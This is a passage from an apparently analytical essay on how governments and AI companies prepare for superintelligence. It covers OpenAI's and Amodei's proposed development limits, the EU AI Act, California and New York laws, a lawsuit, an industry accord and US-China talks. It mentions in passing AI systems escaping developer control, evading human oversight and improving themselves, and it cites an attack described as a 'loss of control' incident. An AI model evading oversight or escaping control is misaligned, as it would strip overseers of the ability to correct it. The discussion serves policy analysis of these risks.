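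For the first limit, OpenAI suggests requiring developers to show that they can monitor their models reliably. This is sensible but demanding for OpenAI, whose newest model is harder to monitor in some tests than the previous one. If OpenAI had applied a strict version of this rule in November, it might have had to delay GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. In September it had called for international safety standards that would not automatically require licences or reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Amodei's proposal, which he published a few hours before OpenAI's, goes further but has not become law. It would make outside testing mandatory and let regulators block internal training as well as public release. It would also limit recursive self-improvement,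 in which AI systems develop their own successors. Amodei's proposal answers Bostrom's concern better than OpenAI's does, because a superintelligence might do its damage before its makers released it.

### Laws and agreements

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over the most capable models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI. It can demand information, test models, impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover and order a model off the European market. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of human control among the risks developers must assess. The main weakness is that taking a model off the market doesn't stop its developer from using it elsewhere. OpenAI says its compliance process covers models it has released, but covers internal models only in some cases involving the risk that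 a model gets around human oversight.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires companies that train the largest models to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including a model escaping its developer's control, and to report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't require the companies' plans to work, and its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how it meets both this law and the European code. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027.

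In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and said that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control," according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested those claims yet. If the state wins, other developers will have a stronger financial reason to prevent such incidents, but a lawsuit comes after the harm and can't undo an irreversible loss of control.

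In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies agreed in September to strengthen their internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but it has had some effect, since OpenAI gives it as one reason for admitting the four groups of assessors. The accord deals with how companies manage their present systems and doesn't set a point at which they would have to stop.

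Skeptics of superintelligence may find these measures adequate, or even too ambitious. Narayanan and Kapoor would judge preparedness by how well hospitals, power grids and other services could withstand an attack, which these laws and agreements don't measure. In their view, a government can be well prepared for AI without having any policy on superintelligence.

For those who share Bostrom's view, the largest gap in preparation is in cooperation between countries. Axios reported that after a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular exchange that Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue." China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." In 2014, Bostrom could only hope for such talks. The incident channel could help if a system escaped in one country and attacked the other, because officials would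 already know whom to call.

The US and Chinese governments have not announced any limit on what their developers may build. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. Even a strict US law binding every American company would therefore allow a pause of only about that length before Chinese developers caught up. A longer pause would require China's agreement.
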